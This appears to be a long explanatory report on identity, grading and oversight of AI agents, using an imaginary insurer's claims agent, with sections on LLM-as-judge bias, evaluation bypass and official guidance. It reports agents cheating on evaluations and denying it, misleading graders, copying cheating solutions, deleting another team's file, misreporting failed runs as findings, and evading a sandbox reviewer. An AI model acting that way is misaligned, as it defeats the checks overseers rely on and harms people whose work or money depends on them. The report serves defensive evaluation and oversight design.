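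The test also assumes that the dangerous actions would have reached the reviewer. In normal use, auto-review considers only actions that need approval. The agents sent their first messages to one another with a credential that OpenAI had given them, on a service they were supposed to use, so a reviewer that checks only actions crossing the sandbox's boundary might never have received them. Trębacz and colleagues similarly warn that a model deliberately hiding its intentions could act within the sandbox or write a request that looks harmless. They recommend also monitoring the agent's reasoning, which auto-review does not read.

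## Models that grade other models: scores and who stands behind them

A reviewer model's approval takes effect at once, but a grader's score may be stored for weeks before anyone acts on it. Suppose the imaginary insurer's managers have decided to raise the claims agent's limit from £500 to £1,000 once at least 90% of a sample of 400 finished claims pass. A wrong score could then lead them to give the agent more authority over every later claim.

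Evaluation bypass means getting a good score or an approval without doing what the evaluation was meant to check. An agent can do this by cheating, and a staff member can do it by changing the evaluation or its results. A score can also be wrong without any dishonesty if the grader makes a mistake.

### One job on Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock is an AWS service through which companies use and test language models. It offers evaluation jobs in which one model grades another's answers. If the insurer used it to score claims, a job would run like this:

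1. An analyst signs in under her human identity and creates the job. She selects the grader (AWS calls it the evaluator model), the measures it will score, a file of test material, a place for the results and a service role.
2. Bedrock takes on the service role, which AWS's *Service role requirements for model evaluation jobs* (2026) defines as a role that a service assumes to act on the customer's behalf.
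3. Under that role, Bedrock reads the test file and sends its contents to the grader.
4. The grader returns its scores.
5. Bedrock writes the scores to the place the analyst chose.

The analyst needs her own permissions to create the job, but a service role gives the job access to the insurer's data. According to AWS's *Required service role permissions for creating a model evaluation job*, the role also allows Bedrock to call the grader. Software can also create jobs, according to AWS's *Create a model evaluation job that uses an LLM as a judge*, so for a nightly run the insurer would replace the analyst with a program. That program would need an application identity.

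The grader receives and returns text without logging in, and the service role does everything that requires permission. The service role is therefore the judge identity here, but its list of permissions does not show which model produced a given set of scores.

The test file can contain answers that the insurer has already collected. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Model Evaluation LLM-as-a-judge is now generally available* (2025) explains that these may come from any model or application, including one outside Bedrock, and can include its intermediate steps. The insurer can therefore have the claims agent's real work graded without running the agent again. But Bedrock then grades whatever text is in the file without any contact with the agent, so only the insurer's own records can establish that the agent wrote it.

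Both the test file and the results are in S3, Amazon's file storage, as AWS's *Creating a RAG evaluation job in Amazon Bedrock* describes for systems that look up documents before they answer. Several people could therefore affect a score:

| Part of the job | Who could change it |
|---|---|
| The test questions and the agent's answers | Anyone who can write to the storage that holds the test file |
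| The grader and the measures it scores | Whoever creates the job |
| What the job can access | An IAM administrator, who can edit the service role |
| The stored scores | Anyone who can write to the results location |

The role may do little to restrict which model does the grading. The example policy in AWS's *Service role requirements for knowledge base evaluation jobs* covers whole groups of models, such as every model the customer has imported, so someone could replace the grader under that policy without changing the role. The guide also requires the role to trust evaluation jobs in general, not one named job, so the role's name alone does not identify the job that produced a score.

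### Errors, cheating and alteration

The remedy for a wrong score depends on how it became wrong.

| What went wrong | Example at the insurer | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The grader made a mistake | It passes a claim in which the agent overlooked a changed bank account | Calibration: people grade some of the same claims, and the insurer compares the verdicts |
| The agent cheated | It marks a claim as checked without checking the damage | Isolation: the agent cannot read the expected answers or change the logs that the grader reads |
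| Someone altered the job | A developer removes difficult claims from the test file, or changes a stored 86% to 92% | Restricted write access and signed results |

Each remedy leaves the other problems unsolved. A signature on a mistaken score proves only that nobody has changed the score since it was signed. A grader that agrees perfectly with people does not stop a developer from editing the table of scores afterwards. Even the best-protected table can contain scores that an agent obtained by cheating.

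### How well graders agree with people

Calibration matters most when the quality of work is a matter of judgement. In "TASTE" (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model matched the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance, and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

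With only 92 pairs, luck matters. The standard error of a guesser's score, a measure of how far chance typically moves it, is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 92) ≈ 5 percentage points

The best model scored about two standard errors above guessing, and small differences between the newer models mean little. The rerun gives no sign that newer models are better at this task.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch's staff graded the results by hand, so these preferences did not affect the scores.

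*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an earlier round in October, with 11 tasks in five areas and one attempt at each. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grader at the insurer could make the same mistake. If the test file cut off long claim records, the grader might fail the agent over checks that were recorded on the missing pages.

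Preference for machine-written work also appears in hiring. Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) quotes an experiment in which models favoured résumés they had written over human-written ones, even when the quality of the content was similar. The measured bias ranged from 68% to 88% across major models. If the insurer asked a grader to compare the agent's claims with the adjusters', the agent might win because of how it writes. Comparing both sets of claims with verdicts from experienced staff would expose this.

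The insurer can also collect the staff verdicts in Bedrock, which offers jobs with human raters. AWS allows up to 1,000 prompts in a custom test file for these jobs, enough for the insurer's 400 claims.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to favour answers from its own model. It is hard to measure because a model that ranks its own answer first may have written the best answer.

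Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, dealt with this by having several judges rank exactly the same answers. They took two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. All eight answered 620 questions that practising US doctors had asked, and each then scored and ranked all eight answers to every question. The researchers removed the models' names and shuffled the order. They calculated the bias for each answer as:

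bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from its own model

Rank 1 is best, so a positive number means the model ranked its own answer higher than the other models did. All eight models had a positive bias, with an average of 1.22 places.

The average ranks in this table follow from the win rates and biases that Ansari and colleagues published. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answer above 89.5% of its seven rivals, which gives an average rank of 1 + 7 × (1 − 0.895) ≈ 1.7.

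| Model | Average rank it gave its own answers | Average rank from the other judges | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked its own answers first, but the other judges also ranked them highly. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers near the top when the other judges placed them in the middle. A measure that counted only first-place rankings would make Opus look like the more biased of the two.

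Hiding the models' names did not remove the bias. On 200 of the questions, the bias was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them visible. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference. The researchers suggest that judges respond to style, formatting and ways of reasoning that resemble their own. The models also judged 1,600 simulated conversations with patients, one by each model for each of 200 scenarios. There the bias was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

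Scores and ranks sometimes disagreed about whether a judge favoured its own answers. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of their rivals. It was a strict marker in general, but less strict with its own answers. The insurer's 90% rule uses a fixed pass mark, so its result depends on the grader's overall strictness as well as any favouritism.

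The doctors' review of the answers is incomplete, so the study shows that models rate their own answers differently than other models do, but not which ratings are right. A model with an unusual position on a medical question will include it in its answers and then mark it as correct when judging them. That is still a problem for anyone who uses the model as an independent check.

Other studies find smaller effects or none. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, analysed 7,489 verdicts and found modest leniency towards models from the judge's own family, after allowing for how strict each judge was and how good each model's answers were. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and LLaMA judges favoured their own families by 3.80 and 2.63 percentage points, but a Qwen judge was 2.78 points harsher on its own family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*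 (2026) compared model judges with human raters and found no significant own-family preference in any of three families.

That last study separates bias from real quality better than Ansari and colleagues' does because it has a comparison with people, though it included older models such as Llama 3.1. Newer models are not clearly less biased. Yang, Hu and colleagues studied 20 models for *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could increase it, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). The bias varies so much between judges that the insurer has to measure it for the grader it uses.

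### Why the model family belongs in the grader's record

A model family is a developer's group of related models, such as Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked their family's two answers an average of 1.27 places higher than outside judges did, almost the same as the bias towards a judge's own model. That average includes the judge's own answers, so it does not prove a separate preference for relatives, but it still gives a company good reason not to treat a model's close relative as an independent grader.

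An ordinary service account has no field for the grader's model family, and the service role on Bedrock would look the same for any family. The insurer should therefore record the grader's family, exact version and instructions alongside its permissions, and record the same details for the agent. It could then mark every score where the two families match.

The relationship between a grader and the agent it grades can change even if nobody changes the grader. Suppose the insurer's agent runs on a GPT model and its grader is a Claude model. If the insurer later moves the agent to Claude, the grader's version, role and permissions stay the same, but it is now grading a model from its own family. Any rise in the scores might come from better work or from a style similar to the grader's own. A record of both model families would at least alert someone to the second possibility.

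Models from different companies may still be closely related. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research in which judges also favoured models that behaved similarly to them. Two developers' models could resemble each other because of similar training, so even when a judge comes from a different model family, its scores still need to be tested against human verdicts.

Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different families. This reduces the influence of any one model's preferences, but the judges on a panel can still share a preference. On their medical questions, judges ranked an answer about 1.3 places higher when it was twice as long. Longer answers may have been more complete, but if the judges favor length itself, adding more judges will not help. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* similarly warns against treating agreement among models as agreement with people.

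### When the agent cheats

Even a grader with excellent judgement can be wrong if the agent has found a way to score well without doing the task. Developers call this reward hacking. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

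| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios covered 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. With so few scenarios, the gap between 0.8% and 1.1% means little, but the one between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to dismiss. Two of Google's newer models did much better than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

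Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes both tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was using. The insurer would need to give that agent narrower permissions and grade what it did to other people's work as well as whether it finished, because hiding the expected answers would not have prevented the deletion.

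A rate per run also does not tell a manager how many good scores are false. Michael Kouremetis of the security firm Dreadnode measured this on cybersecurity tasks. In Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, 22 models attempted 23 tasks under three sets of instructions, and the study checked all 1,518 records for cheating. With the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating:

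41.5% × (1 − 0.371) ≈ 26.1%

More than a third of the apparent successes were false. These were hacking tasks, and a claims agent may cheat much less, but an automatic pass rate alone would not show whether it does.

Telling agents not to cheat helps but is not enough. The strictest instructions in Kouremetis's study reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still obtained passes by cheating, and in four the instructions made cheating more common. Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated is also unreliable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating, and that most did not admit it when asked.

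Isolation therefore has to cover anything that could help an agent cheat. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train models on them. The insurer should keep expected answers and the grader's instructions in storage that the agent's identity cannot read, and have the policy database and payment service write their own logs. During the July incident, agents tried to mislead automated graders but did not affect the logs the graders read.

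Agents should not be able to see one another's graded work either. EconoTimes' *Harvard Job-Market Paper Finds AI Agents Copy Accepted Cheating Solutions at 94%* (2026) describes experiments by Sumer Vaid with 20,111 agents from six models. Of the coding agents that saw an accepted cheating solution, 94% copied one. If the insurer's agents were taught from a shared folder of high-scoring claims, a single undetected cheat in it could spread to many of them.

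### Who changed the number

Published scores can change for legitimate reasons and still leave readers unsure what happened. OpenAI's release announcement for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 first gave a hallucination rate (how often the model makes things up) of 4.2%. Fortune compared archived copies of the page and found that this had changed to 2% a few hours later. The rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4% at the same time, and four other measures changed too. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the models' performance. That may well be right, but readers needed an outside archive to learn of the changes.

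The software around a model can affect a score even more. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on its well-known reasoning test with two harnesses, the programs that present the tasks and collect the answers. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. ARC Prize published both figures, so readers could see the harness's effect, which a table listing only the model's name and 99.9% would have hidden.

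The insurer can start by allowing only the service role to write results. The storage should keep every earlier version of a file. The claims agent's developers should be able to read the scores but not edit the test file, choose the grader or change the service role. The same separation of duties already applies to payments.

Signed results add protection against someone who gets past those restrictions. A fingerprint, the short code calculated from a file's contents, changes whenever the file does. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026), a study of how early funders notice new scientific topics, publishes fingerprints of its research plan and results files so that a reader can check whether a file is the one the study lists. It also states that some of these fingerprints have no external timestamp. Without one, someone who controls both the file and the list could change the file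 and calculate a new fingerprint.

For the insurer, a separate signing service could hold the key and sign a record as soon as each job ends:

signature = Sign(signing service's key, job number, test-file fingerprint, results fingerprint, agent version, grader family and version, grader-instructions fingerprint, harness version)

Managers would accept only scores with a valid signature. If a developer changed a score from 86% to 92%, the file would no longer match its fingerprint, and the developer could not sign a new record without the key.

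The job number protects against a less obvious problem. Suppose the agent would pass 88% of claims in the long run. A random sample of 400 would still reach the 90% threshold about 12% of the time, by luck. If someone ran five jobs on fresh samples and reported only the best, the chance would be:

1 − (1 − 0.12)^5 ≈ 47%

All five of those results could have genuine signatures. If job numbers run in sequence and the signing service keeps the full list, a manager can see that four other results exist and ask about them.

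### A new grader and an unchanged agent

A change of grader can raise a score without cheating or tampering. Suppose the insurer's sample contains 400 finished claims. The agent handled 340 properly and 60 badly, so an accurate score would be 85%, but the managers don't know this. The insurer grades the sample with version 3 of its grader, then switches to version 4 and grades the same claims again.

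| | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Properly handled claims that pass | 334 of 340 | 334 of 340 |
| Badly handled claims that pass | 18 of 60 | 32 of 60 |
| Total that pass | 352 of 400 | 366 of 400 |
| Pass rate | 88.0% | 91.5% |
| Decision under the 90% rule | Keep the £500 limit | Raise the limit to £1,000 |

The agent's model, instructions, permissions and work are identical in both columns. Version 4 is worse at detecting bad claims, and its mistakes double the largest payment the agent can make. If the table of scores recorded only the service role, the managers would see an apparent improvement of 3.5 points.

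Calibration can correct both results. Experienced adjusters grade some of the claims themselves, and the insurer uses their verdicts to estimate how often the grader passes good claims and how often it passes bad ones. It can then work backwards:

share handled properly = (pass rate − share of bad claims that pass) ÷ (share of good claims that pass − share of bad claims that pass)

For the two versions:

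version 3: (0.880 − 0.300) ÷ (0.982 − 0.300) ≈ 85%
version 4: (0.915 − 0.533) ÷ (0.982 − 0.533) ≈ 85%

The corrected results agree, and both are below the threshold. In practice they would be less exact, because people make mistakes too and a small sample contains few bad claims. If the adjusters found only 20 bad claims, the estimated share of bad claims that version 4 passes could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points. The insurer should check more of the claims that look difficult, adjust the calculation for having oversampled them, and require a result that exceeds 90% by some margin.

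It should also treat version 4 as a new judge. Before the switch, both versions should grade the same claims, and adjusters should start with those on which the versions disagree. There are at least 14 of these, which would take at most an afternoon to review. Until someone other than the agent's developer has approved the new version, its scores should not count towards the higher limit.

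## Official guidance and sector rules

Official texts narrow some of the imaginary insurer's choices about which of the safeguards described here to adopt. NIST and the Singapore government offer voluntary guidance on AI agents. US health privacy law and the card industry's security standard are binding, but both predate such agents.

### NIST's concept paper

The February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues comes from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products. It proposes a project and places no obligations on anyone. Besides some general questions, the public had until 2 April to comment on five subjects:

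| Subject | Some of NIST's questions | What the answer would settle at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | What information does an agent's identity need, and should it be tied to particular hardware, software or parts of an organisation? | Whether the claims agent is still the same agent after it moves to another cloud |
| Authentication | What counts as strong authentication, and how should companies issue, update and revoke keys? | How the agent gets a new key after a suspected theft |
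| Authorisation | How can an agent prove its authority for one action, and how can its identity be bound to that of the person who approves? | How the payment service knows that the adjuster assigned claim 4417 |
| Audit | How can logs of actions and intent be made tamper-proof and traceable to a person's authorisation? | Whether the insurer can prove a year later who authorised the £340 |
| Prompt injection | Which controls prevent it, and which limit the harm afterwards? | What the agent can still do after it reads a hidden instruction |

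The audit questions mention non-repudiation, which means having evidence strong enough that a party cannot credibly deny what it did. Two industry groups, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition, addressed this in their comments. According to Kotz, in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, they want companies to be able to reconstruct a failure and to separate what the person intended from what the agent did. A delegated token only partly helps, because it records that the adjuster assigned the claim but not what she expected the agent to do with it.

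The identity company SpruceID compares prompt injection to holding a false face up to a face-recognition camera. Designers of face-recognition systems expect such attacks and use several layers of protection, some to detect an attack and others to limit what it achieves. This layered approach agrees with the NCSC's advice to plan for an injection that succeeds.

The project would build on OAuth, MCP, SPIFFE and three other standards, including one that automates creating and removing accounts across systems. Booth and colleagues limit the project to agents that take instructions, gather more material, process it and may then act. They exclude systems that only look up documents before a model answers, and systems whose model uses only its training data. They also exclude agents from untrusted outside sources for now, but may cover them later.

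The claims agent is therefore within the project's scope. The web application that sends an invoice away for a summary is probably outside it, and so is a policyholder's own AI assistant that files her claim. Starting with agents that a company controls makes sense, but the insurer knows least about the policyholder's assistant and has the fewest ways to restrict it.

### From 600 responses to a planned project

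NIST published *Back to the Future* on 27 August 2026, drawing on comments it had received. The post covers shared and long-lived credentials, overly broad access, and two habits that companies may not recognise as identity problems.

The first is running an agent on an employee's computer under her own account, which also makes it hard for the company to keep a central list of such agents. The other is relying too much on human approval. Fisher and Galluzzo compare approval fatigue to an attack in which someone repeatedly sends a victim login prompts until she approves one. An agent could also misuse an MCP feature that lets it request more information mid-task, by asking for the user's password and then impersonating her. MCP's rules warn against using the feature for sensitive information.

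Customers' agents are harder to manage than employees' agents. If a policyholder gives her login to an assistant, the insurer may be unable to tell whether she or the assistant is using the account. The FIDO Alliance, a standards body for logins, is studying ways to give agents authenticators bound to their users, but Fisher and Galluzzo describe that work as early. They expect people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy.

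The August post had recommended a draft on token management, and on 15 September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. The second post in the agent series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), came out on 27 October.

Galluzzo was due to present the consultation results at an identity conference on 10 November. The programme entry, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), reports over 600 formal responses and still describes the NCCoE project as planned. The project's main product is supposed to be a practice guide with example systems. Until the guide exists, the insurer can use NIST's older standards and its posts, but it has no NIST reference design to compare its agents against.

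In August, the US intelligence official Doug Cossa said the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an AI agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### Should agents be a separate class?

Most participants in this dispute agree that each agent should have its own identity. Fisher and Galluzzo want agents to be "first-class entities" with their own identifiers, credentials and permissions. Enterprise Security Tech reports that guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners also recommends a distinct identity for every agent. The participants disagree about whether agents can use the same kind of identity record as other software or need a new kind with its own rules.

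The argument for using existing records to identify agents begins with the fact that an agent is a running program. Workload identity can already establish which program is calling, and OAuth can express whom it is acting for and what it may do. Companies know how to operate both. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that agents were a recurring theme at the November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains OAuth. She found much of the discussion familiar because internet standards groups have worked on delegation, accountability and privacy for decades.

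Some practical evidence also supports this view. Many failures come from old habits such as sharing secrets, and a new identity class can introduce its own errors, as Microsoft's Agent ID Administrator flaw did.

Bradshaw (2026) takes the opposing view in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, arguing that an agent's record has to include things that a service account's does not: a named sponsor, a limited mandate, a stated level of autonomy and evidence that would hold up in an investigation. He illustrates the need with an imaginary purchasing agent that runs on an old service account. It places orders beyond its authority, renews contracts at outdated prices and changes suppliers' bank details.

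The story is plausible but invented, and much of the damage in it comes from ordinary faults. The account had broad permissions and long-lived credentials, and the finance system automatically approved the changed bank details. A conventional program with a bug could have done some of the same things. Bradshaw's stronger point is that nobody had declared how much the agent could decide for itself, a question that hardly arises with conventional software.

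Others object that permissions granted in advance cannot account for changes in an agent's behaviour. 1Password, which sells credential management, argues that authorisation has to adapt to those changes in real time. A reader who commented on NIST's post wrote that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission". That is true, but a separate class of identity would not control what the agent does with its permissions either.

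In another comment on the post, a contributor from Hushmesh, which is developing an alternative design, made the better argument that a company accepting another company's agent also has to trust that company's servers, staff and key management. These dependencies accumulate when the agent calls agents at other companies. Companies can use existing standards to exchange signed statements, but the standards cannot establish that the signing company is well run. The NCCoE project will not test this situation at first because it excludes untrusted external agents.

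Neither side compares companies that use a separate class with companies that use well-managed service accounts, so the evidence doesn't settle the dispute. The existing-standards side has the better case on authentication for agents that stay inside one company, but the other side is right about the record. The insurer could meet most of Bradshaw's list by adding fields to an ordinary service account, but someone would have to make those fields compulsory, and a separate class is one way to do that.

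Flanagan asks why anyone wants to identify an agent in the first place, and what that means for the people it acts for. If every service required the policyholder's assistant to present the same permanent identifier, companies could combine their records and track her across services. A service that only has to check that the assistant is allowed to file this claim does not need such an identifier.

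### Health records under HIPAA

Suppose a US health insurer uses a similar claims agent, which reads medical records. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers health insurers, and its Security Rule protects electronic health information that identifies patients. Four of its provisions affect how the agent signs in:

| Provision | What the text requires | Does it clearly cover an agent? |
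|---|---|---|
| Access control | Access only for "persons or software programs" with access rights | Yes |
| Unique user identification | "Assign a unique name and/or number for identifying and tracking user identity" | Only if the agent is a user |
| Authentication | Procedures to verify that a "person or entity" seeking access is the one claimed | Only if the agent is an entity |
| Audit controls | Means of recording and examining activity in systems that hold the information | Yes, because the agent's work is activity in those systems |

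The HIPAA Security Rule defines a user as "a person or entity with authorized access". HIPAA's general definition of a person includes human beings, corporations and other public or private entities. An agent is neither a human being nor an organisation, and the rule does not specify whether "entity" could include a program.

Anything more specific about agents is a legal inference that lawyers can argue either way. The argument for a narrow reading is that the drafters named software programs in the access provision but left them out of the definition of a user, which suggests that they did not think of a program as a user. The argument for a broader reading is that unique identifiers exist so that an insurer can trace who opened a patient's record, and an unidentified agent defeats that purpose as much as an unidentified employee does. The statement "HIPAA requires a unique ID for every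 AI agent" is therefore an interpretation, though following it takes little effort.

The argument against letting the agent use the adjuster's login is much stronger, because it holds on either reading. The adjuster is certainly a user, so her identifier has to identify and track her. It can't do that reliably if a program is responsible for half the records opened under it.

In January 2025 the US health department proposed that insurers and others assign unique identifiers to their technology assets, including software, as well as to users. This change would reduce the uncertainty, but the proposal is not binding, and it would not settle whether hundreds of copies of one agent count as one asset or many.

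### Application accounts under PCI DSS

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is an industry standard for companies that store, process or transmit card details. Banks and card companies enforce it through their contracts. It would apply to the household insurer, for example, if the insurer added an agent that refunds premiums to customers' cards using an account on a system that holds card numbers.

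PCI DSS deals with software accounts much more directly than HIPAA does. It has requirements for "application and system accounts", which run processes or perform tasks and which individuals do not normally use. The refund agent's account fits that description. These requirements in version 4.0.1 have been mandatory since 31 March 2025:

| Requirement | What the text requires | Effect on the refund agent |
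|---|---|---|
| 7.2.5 | The least privileges the application needs to operate, and access only where it is specifically required | No access to card records that refunds do not need |
| 7.2.5.1 | Periodic reviews of access, with management's acknowledgement that it is still appropriate | A manager has to look at the account again |
| 8.6.1 | No interactive login except in exceptional circumstances, with management approval and every action attributable to an individual | A developer cannot routinely sign in as the agent |
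| 8.6.2 | No hard-coded passwords for accounts that allow interactive login | No such password in the agent's code or settings files |
| 8.6.3 | Passwords changed periodically and whenever the company suspects a compromise | The insurer has to set a schedule and justify it |

Applying these rules to an agent still takes some inference. A developer can list the privileges needed by a program that issues refunds in a fixed sequence, but an agent that chooses its own steps might use different tools for two similar refunds. The text does not specify whether the insurer should grant every privilege the agent has ever needed or only those that most refunds need. Granting fewer privileges and sending unusual refunds to a person fits the purpose of the rule better.

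PCI DSS restricts interactive login, in which an individual signs in directly to an application's account. An agent that operates a browser may type a user name and password into the same login page, but it is not an individual, so the restriction, read literally, does not apply to it. The restriction exists because a shared account hides who acted, and that reason applies fully if several agents use the account.

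The password rules have a similar limit, because they refer to passwords and passphrases, while many agents use API keys or tokens. A security assessor may reasonably expect the insurer to treat a long-lived key with the same care, but the wording of 8.6.2 and 8.6.3 does not require it.

PCI DSS also requires multi-factor authentication for access to systems that hold card data, but exempts application accounts that perform automated functions. The exemption is sensible because an agent has no phone to use as a second factor. It gives the insurer another reason not to run the agent under the adjuster's account, which does require one.

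### Singapore's framework

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) gives recommendations on matters about which NIST is still asking questions. IMDA is Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, and its framework is voluntary. The first version appeared in January 2026. IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies, and the advice on identity became firmer:

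| Subject | Version 1.0, January | Version 1.5, May |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Each agent has its own | Each agent has its own, and others can verify it cryptographically |
| Accountability | The identity "may need to be tied" to a supervising agent, a user or a department | The identity should be tied to one of them |
| Inventory | Not part of the advice on identity | A central system issues and tracks all agent identities and permissions |
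| Authority | A person should not give an agent more authority than she has | The same, and by default the authority is narrow, temporary and non-transferable |

Both versions recommend recording the capacity in which an agent acts. The insurer's log would then show whether the agent paid a claim on the adjuster's behalf or overnight on its own authority. If authority is non-transferable, a sub-agent needs its own token and cannot use the claims agent's.

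ServiceNow suggests giving an agent its own account when it needs more access than its callers, which conflicts with the rule that an agent should not exceed the authority of the person directing it. IMDA called this limit a rule of thumb in January and kept that wording in May, so a company could justify an exception if it guarded against the confused deputy problem.

IMDA's accountability advice allows an agent's identity to be tied to a supervising agent, which is a weak option. If the claims agent's identity is tied only to a supervising agent, and that agent's identity to another, the insurer may have to follow several records to find a person. Microsoft's directory avoids this by requiring a person or group as sponsor. IMDA insists elsewhere that organisations and the people who oversee agents remain accountable, so the insurer should make sure every chain ends with a named person or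 department.

The framework also divides responsibility among senior managers, who decide what agents may be used for; product teams, who build and monitor them; security teams; and users. It advises companies that buy agents to ask the vendor for narrowly scoped API keys, a separate identity token for each agent, and logs of tool calls. A company could have used this list before connecting Drift to Salesforce.

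A case study in the framework describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues the agent a signed credential that lists the employee records it may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and logs the ones it blocks. The agent receives only reference codes, never salary figures or bank account numbers. The case study relies on the company's own description and includes no test results. Still, each credential gives one agent authority from one person for one month, and the insurer could copy this design for its overnight queue.

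IMDA also recommends checking whether human approval still works. A company can measure how often people reject an agent's requests and how quickly they respond. Few rejections and fast responses may mean people no longer read the requests, but few rejections may also mean the agent makes few mistakes. The company could tell which by occasionally inserting a request it knows is wrong, as Anthropic did in its study of programmers.

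The framework warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did, which is relevant to NIST's question about logging intent. A tamper-proof log would preserve the claims agent's stated reason for a payment, but that reason could still be false.

### Judge models in the official texts

None of these texts treats a judge model as a party with its own identity. Booth and colleagues do not mention judge models, nor does NIST's August post, and the approval they discuss is approval by a person. The NCCoE project's scope could cover some reviewers unintentionally, because a reviewer that can look up missing information before it answers, like the one in Codex, resembles the agents NIST describes. A reviewer that only reads its input and returns a verdict probably does not resemble them.

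Singapore's framework comes closer to covering judges, because IMDA suggests using agents to monitor other agents. A monitoring agent would need its own identity, as any other agent would. But the advice on identity doesn't separately address an agent whose verdict decides what another agent may do.

One of the framework's case studies contains such a judge. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built a system that answers security questionnaires and had a language model criticise each draft. If no draft satisfied both the model and a set of automatic measurements within three attempts, the system stopped the agent's work. The judge could therefore end a task, yet the case study presents it only as a way to improve accuracy. It mentions no account for the judge, no record of its version and no one responsible for its pass mark.

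HIPAA would require access rights for a reviewer that reads medical records, because the reviewer is a software program. PCI DSS would apply to the reviewer's account if it could reach card data. Both requirements depend on access to protected information, but a reviewer's power comes from its verdict. The insurer could let its refund reviewer see only a claim number, an amount and confirmation that the card matches the original payment. That would be good security, but it would also put the reviewer largely outside rules based on access to card numbers, even though it would still approve every refund. Neither text's identity provisions require the insurer to record which model approves the refunds or who can change its instructions.

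## A register of every identity, worked through for one deployment

The insurer can record its judge models even though no official text requires it to. The natural place is a register with one row for each identity, whether it belongs to a person, a program or a model. If the claims agent starts making strange payments at midnight, whoever is on call should be able to find its row, see who is responsible for it and switch the agent off.

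### The completed register

The register below has nine fields, split across two tables. All its names, amounts and times are illustrative.

| Identity | Owner | Acts for | Credential and lifetime | Greatest permitted authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjuster | Her team leader | The insurer | Password and phone code; 8-hour session | 20 operations on each of her 300 claims; payments up to £2,000 |
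| Web application | Head of digital services | The insurer, whoever is using it | API key; 30 days | 30 model calls a minute; £100 a day |
| Claims agent | Head of household claims | The adjuster who assigned the claim | Token for one claim; 5 minutes | 5 operations on any claim assigned to it; payments up to £500 each and £15,000 a day |
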